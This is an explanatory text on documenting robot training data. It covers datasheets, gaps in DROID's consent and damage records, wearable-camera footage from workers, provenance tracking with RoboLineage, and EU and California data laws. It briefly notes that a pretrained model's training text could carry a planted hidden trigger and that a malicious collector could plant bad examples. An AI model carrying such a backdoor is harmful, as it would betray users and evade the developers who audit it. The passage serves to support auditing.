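Someone has to choose $d$ and $w$. Engineers can measure the force that breaks a glass, but not how many completed chores a broken glass is worth. A warehouse might accept an occasional dented box in exchange for speed, while a person with brittle bones might want a slower robot even if it finished fewer tasks. The people who live and work around a robot are better placed than its developers to judge such trade-offs, and to identify harms that no sensor records, such as being startled or always being served last. Developers who measure only success give all of these harms a weight of zero.

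## Documenting datasets, outside audits and legal duties

Choosing good demonstrations requires knowing where they came from. A score can show that a recording makes a robot clumsy, but not that an employer rewarded the operator for speed or that someone in the background never agreed to appear. Developers need written records of such facts, and outsiders often have no other source of information.

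### The questions in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that training data come with a datasheet like those manufacturers publish for electronic components, which give each part's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should and should not use it for, and who distributes and maintains it.

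Many of the questions concern people. Creators should explain how they notified the people in the data, reproduce the exact words those people agreed to, and say whether they can withdraw consent later. Creators should also say who collected the data and what the collectors were paid.

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, so they oppose automating the answers. When they tried out drafts on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section. The final version therefore spreads those questions through the other sections.

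A datasheet is the creators' own account of a dataset, and Gebru and colleagues stress that it does not prove what the dataset contains. *AI Data Development* (2025) turns datasheet questions into a score, giving 1 point for a clear statement of purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. This quickly identifies missing documentation, but a clear statement earns the point whether or not it is true.

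### What DROID's documentation covers

DROID is a good dataset to try the questions on because it is public and its creators describe it in detail. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues call it an in-the-wild dataset in *DROID* (2024). It has 76,000 successful demonstrations (350 hours) that people recorded over a year by steering a robot arm with virtual-reality controllers. The arm sat on a wheeled desk so they could move it from room to room.

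| Datasheet question | Answer in DROID's documentation |
|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | 50 people at 13 institutions |
| Where? | 52 buildings in North America, Asia and Europe, with no list of countries |
| What kinds of place? | Offices, kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and others |
| Who appears in the video? | No count or description |
| Can anyone identify individuals? | Yes, at least the collectors |
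| Did the people in the video consent? | No information |
| Did an ethics board review the project? | No information |
| What did collectors and labellers earn? | No information |

The creators' affiliations suggest that DROID was recorded in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The collectors were largely researchers and students. The paper lists them among its co-authors, and according to Mila's *DROID* page, the Montreal team recruited students and recorded coffee-making in the institute's kitchen. A robot trained on DROID therefore learns how a fairly narrow group of people does housework. Khazatsky and colleagues do not give the collectors' ages or say whether any had a disability.

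DROID's best-known figure, its 564 scenes, can be misleading because one kitchen can supply several scenes, such as the fridge, the sink and the stove. The number of buildings, 52, is a better guide to how many households the data could represent, but Khazatsky and colleagues do not say how many of those buildings were homes.

The variety is still valuable. In one experiment, Khazatsky and colleagues trained some policies on 7,362 demonstrations from 20 scenes and others on the same number drawn at random from the whole dataset. The policies trained on the more varied selection performed better when the researchers added distracting objects or changed the task in other ways. A count of scenes therefore helps predict how a robot will perform, provided that users know what counts as a scene.

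### People in the recordings

The collection software reminded operators to keep themselves out of view, but some people evidently appeared anyway. *Exploring the Dataset*, DROID's official guide, mentions blurring faces in the full-resolution video, but only in a note explaining that 20% of the episodes were absent from that version of the release because the team had missed them while blurring and copying.

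The people who collected the DROID data are easy to identify. The documentation of Daft, a data-processing tool that can load DROID, shows that each episode includes the collector's name, the building, and the time to the second. Anyone can therefore work out where a collector was on a given evening.

An auditor could also use these labels to group the recordings by collector and check each group for a careless habit that a robot may have copied. A random code for each collector would work as well as a name, and DROID has such codes too.

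Collectors who don't mention consent may still have asked for it. A university team, for example, may have had approval and not reported it. But a company that wants to use the recordings cannot tell what the people in them agreed to, or whether that included commercial use.

The documentation also has no label for damage, and this gap directly affects behaviour. Collectors marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the release includes about 16,000 failures, but an operator who put the cup away and knocked over a glass would have recorded a success. Adding a question about damage to the collection software would have taken far less work than reviewing 350 hours of video afterwards.

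### How documentation changes when a dataset is copied

In April 2026, NVIDIA released a converted version of DROID. Its *DROID* card on Hugging Face repeats the original counts of scenes and buildings and says the data is ready for commercial use. The card's ethics section makes developers responsible for checking that the data suits their purpose, and does not mention the people in the recordings.

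NVIDIA's version has 71,907 episodes, about 22% fewer than the 92,000 successful and failed episodes in the original paper. NVIDIA acknowledges the difference in the dataset card but doesn't explain it. The DROID team had missed 20% of episodes when blurring faces, which is close to the shortfall, so those episodes may never have reached the full-resolution release that NVIDIA converted. If so, some of the 564 scenes could be missing or have fewer episodes than a reader of the card would expect.

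This is a small discrepancy in a well-documented dataset. Such errors are harder to notice once a developer has mixed the copy with dozens of others and trained a policy on the mixture.

### Cameras on workers and in homes

Robot arms are slow to move from place to place, and operators mostly use them in laboratories. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* that recordings of people doing tasks themselves offer far more variety in objects, lighting and surroundings. Companies have therefore begun to collect first-person video from cameras that people wear as they work.

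In India, thousands of factory workers now wear cameras that record their every movement on the job, as DW reported in *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). Data suppliers sell the footage to companies developing robots for factories and warehouses. Many of the workers fear surveillance and losing their jobs to the robots they are helping to train.

GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation, which found that many workers did not fully know how companies would use the recordings or that the recordings could be sold. The factories were paid for taking part.

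The New York startup Shift cleans homes for free if it can record the work with head-mounted cameras, according to the OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026). The company reportedly anonymises personal data. The OECD's incident monitor lists the service as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm but has not been shown to have done so.

The datasheet questions are harder to answer for these recordings than for DROID. A householder can agree to the exchange but cannot agree for a visiting friend. A factory worker whose manager hands out the cameras may not feel free to refuse. Blurring faces does not hide a family photograph, a prescription on the counter or the layout of a bedroom.

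The terms of the exchange also affect what a robot learns. People who accept free cleaning in return for video may have different kinds of homes from people who refuse. If a factory rewards speed, its recordings will show fast work and any rough handling that goes with it. A developer who buys the footage without knowing about the reward could mistake the rough handling for skill.

### Tracking data from one policy to the next

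Datasheets describe a dataset at one moment, and Gebru and colleagues did not design them to track its later history. Developers of robot policies repeatedly collect new data, retrain and test, so they also need a record of which data went into which version. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that keeps this record:

$$\text{recordings} \to \text{review} \to \text{dataset} \to \text{training} \to \text{policy} \to \text{tests} \to \text{decision}$$

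Each arrow is a saved link with the evidence for that step. Before training, the software freezes the list of selected recordings and stores a digital fingerprint of the data. If version 5 of a policy drops cups but version 4 did not, a developer can see which recordings entered the dataset between the two versions.

AI models do most of the reviewing. They describe what happened in each recording and recommend whether to train on it, and people check the uncertain cases. In a test on 500 recordings, the system's recommendations matched those of human experts 96.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a vision-language model that simply watched the video. The system wrongly admitted about 4 of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected, while the simpler method admitted about 31.

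The system also cut the time spent on work other than data collection from 89.7 minutes to 13.7 for a session of 30 recordings, not counting the initial setup. Policies trained on its selections succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for policies trained on experts' selections. The tests covered only three combinations of robot and training method, and they did not measure how much the stored history contributed to these results.

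A separate experiment gives some evidence that the history itself is useful. The software recommended what to record next, with or without its memory of earlier rounds. After three rounds, a block-stacking policy succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the memory and 70.0% without it, and a drawer-opening policy succeeded in 78.9% with it and 66.7% without it.

All of this depends on the success criteria reviewers use to judge each recording. An operator approves those criteria when setting up the task, and if they ignore damage, a careless recording can pass.

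The same links could make consent easier to withdraw. If a factory worker asked a developer to stop using a recording, the developer could find every dataset that contained it and every policy trained on those datasets. Deleting the file would keep it out of future training, but the existing policies would still have learned from it, so the developer would have to decide whether to retrain them.

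### Collecting failures without causing them

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should plan for safety when they design a dataset, instead of adding it to a finished robot. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations by experts. The paper argues that they should also include failures, rare and dangerous events, ordinary interactions with people, and data from senses such as touch.

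They acknowledge that recording how a robot should behave when a pan catches fire may require someone to start a fire near a robot and its operator. Simulation, as in OopsieVerse, can avoid this danger. So can web video of accidents, but Sinha and colleagues warn that it brings privacy problems and overrepresents some populations.

The advice on incentives is easier to follow. A collector who is judged on volume has a reason to rush, and a malicious one could plant bad examples. A developer can change how collectors are paid before recording begins, which is probably cheaper than filtering out thousands of hurried demonstrations later.

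The paper is a research agenda, so it does not test whether these proposals make robots safer. Behaviour cloning would copy any failures in the training set, so developers would need to label them or use them for another purpose, such as training a system to recognise danger. Khazatsky and colleagues left DROID's failures out of their training experiments.

### Which laws cover training data

No EU law deals specifically with robots, as Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring fairness in service robotics*. The rules depend on what a robot is and does. Most service robots probably fall under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that processes personal data must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and toys and medical devices have their own rules. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that this mix of rules leaves manufacturers unsure of their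 duties, especially when one company builds the robot and another supplies its software from the cloud.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for training data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

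An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment under certain product laws. A household robot's AI is not high-risk merely because the robot is a machine. Road vehicles have separate rules, so Article 10 does not apply directly to self-driving cars.

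The Act's 2024 text set starting dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates or on the 2024 rules for machinery.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, while providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In the official template, providers list broad categories of data and the main websites they collected, so the summary would not let anyone inspect individual images or recordings.

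California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to the public in California must post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources and whether the data contain personal information. The law defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text, images, video and audio, which does not clearly cover a robot's motor commands.

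The table shows the likely result for several kinds of agent. The entries for robots and games are interpretations of the definitions, not settled law.

| Agent | EU Article 10 | EU public summary | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game player | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Household robot | Only if its AI meets the product test | For a general-purpose model inside it, but probably not for the movement policy | For speech or text it generates, but probably not for movements |
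| Self-driving car | Not directly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hiring agent built on a language model | Yes | Yes, from the model's provider | Yes, if it is available to the public |

The robot policies in the middle of the table learn from people most directly, but their demonstrations are the least likely to require public disclosure. Even where Article 10 applies, developers keep the records for regulators and do not have to publish them. These three duties also apply to whoever supplies the AI, not to a company that only films workers and sells the video. Privacy law can fill part of this gap. For example, an EU company that bought footage of recognisable workers in India would have to comply with the GDPR when using it.

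### How much documentation is worth the cost

Gebru and colleagues concede that writing a datasheet always takes time, and that it may reveal trade secrets or expose an organisation to legal claims. Privacy is a harder problem, because checking whether a dataset treats groups equally often requires knowing people's race, age or disability, and collecting that information intrudes on the people the check is meant to protect. It is also impossible to ask the people in billions of web images for consent, or to describe each image by hand.

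These are good reasons to be selective about what to document. A developer can report demographic totals without attaching labels to named people, and can describe how a crawler gathered images without describing every image. Much of the useful information about demonstrations is short: who recorded them, what instructions and incentives they had, what they agreed to, and whether anything broke. Software can store much of the rest. RoboLineage's records took up 68 kilobytes per recording, less than a thousandth of the size of the recording itself.

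The argument for disclosing training data is that outsiders cannot audit it otherwise. Researchers could find the abuse images in LAION's collection because it was public, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on CLIP's training data. Robot developers often have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues point out that they build on pretrained models whose data they cannot fully inspect. Someone could have planted a hidden trigger in such a model's training text.

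Outsiders can still test how a finished robot behaves, as Hundt and colleagues did with CLIPort. Such tests can justify pausing, reworking or winding down a robot, but they often can't show which data caused the fault or how to repair it.

Publishing a dataset that contains abuse images or footage from inside someone's bedroom helps auditors, but it also spreads the harm. It would be better to keep such data private and let independent auditors search it under supervision and publish their counts. The auditors would also need the power to require changes. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues warn that a system can be transparent without being accountable if nobody can act on the information disclosed.
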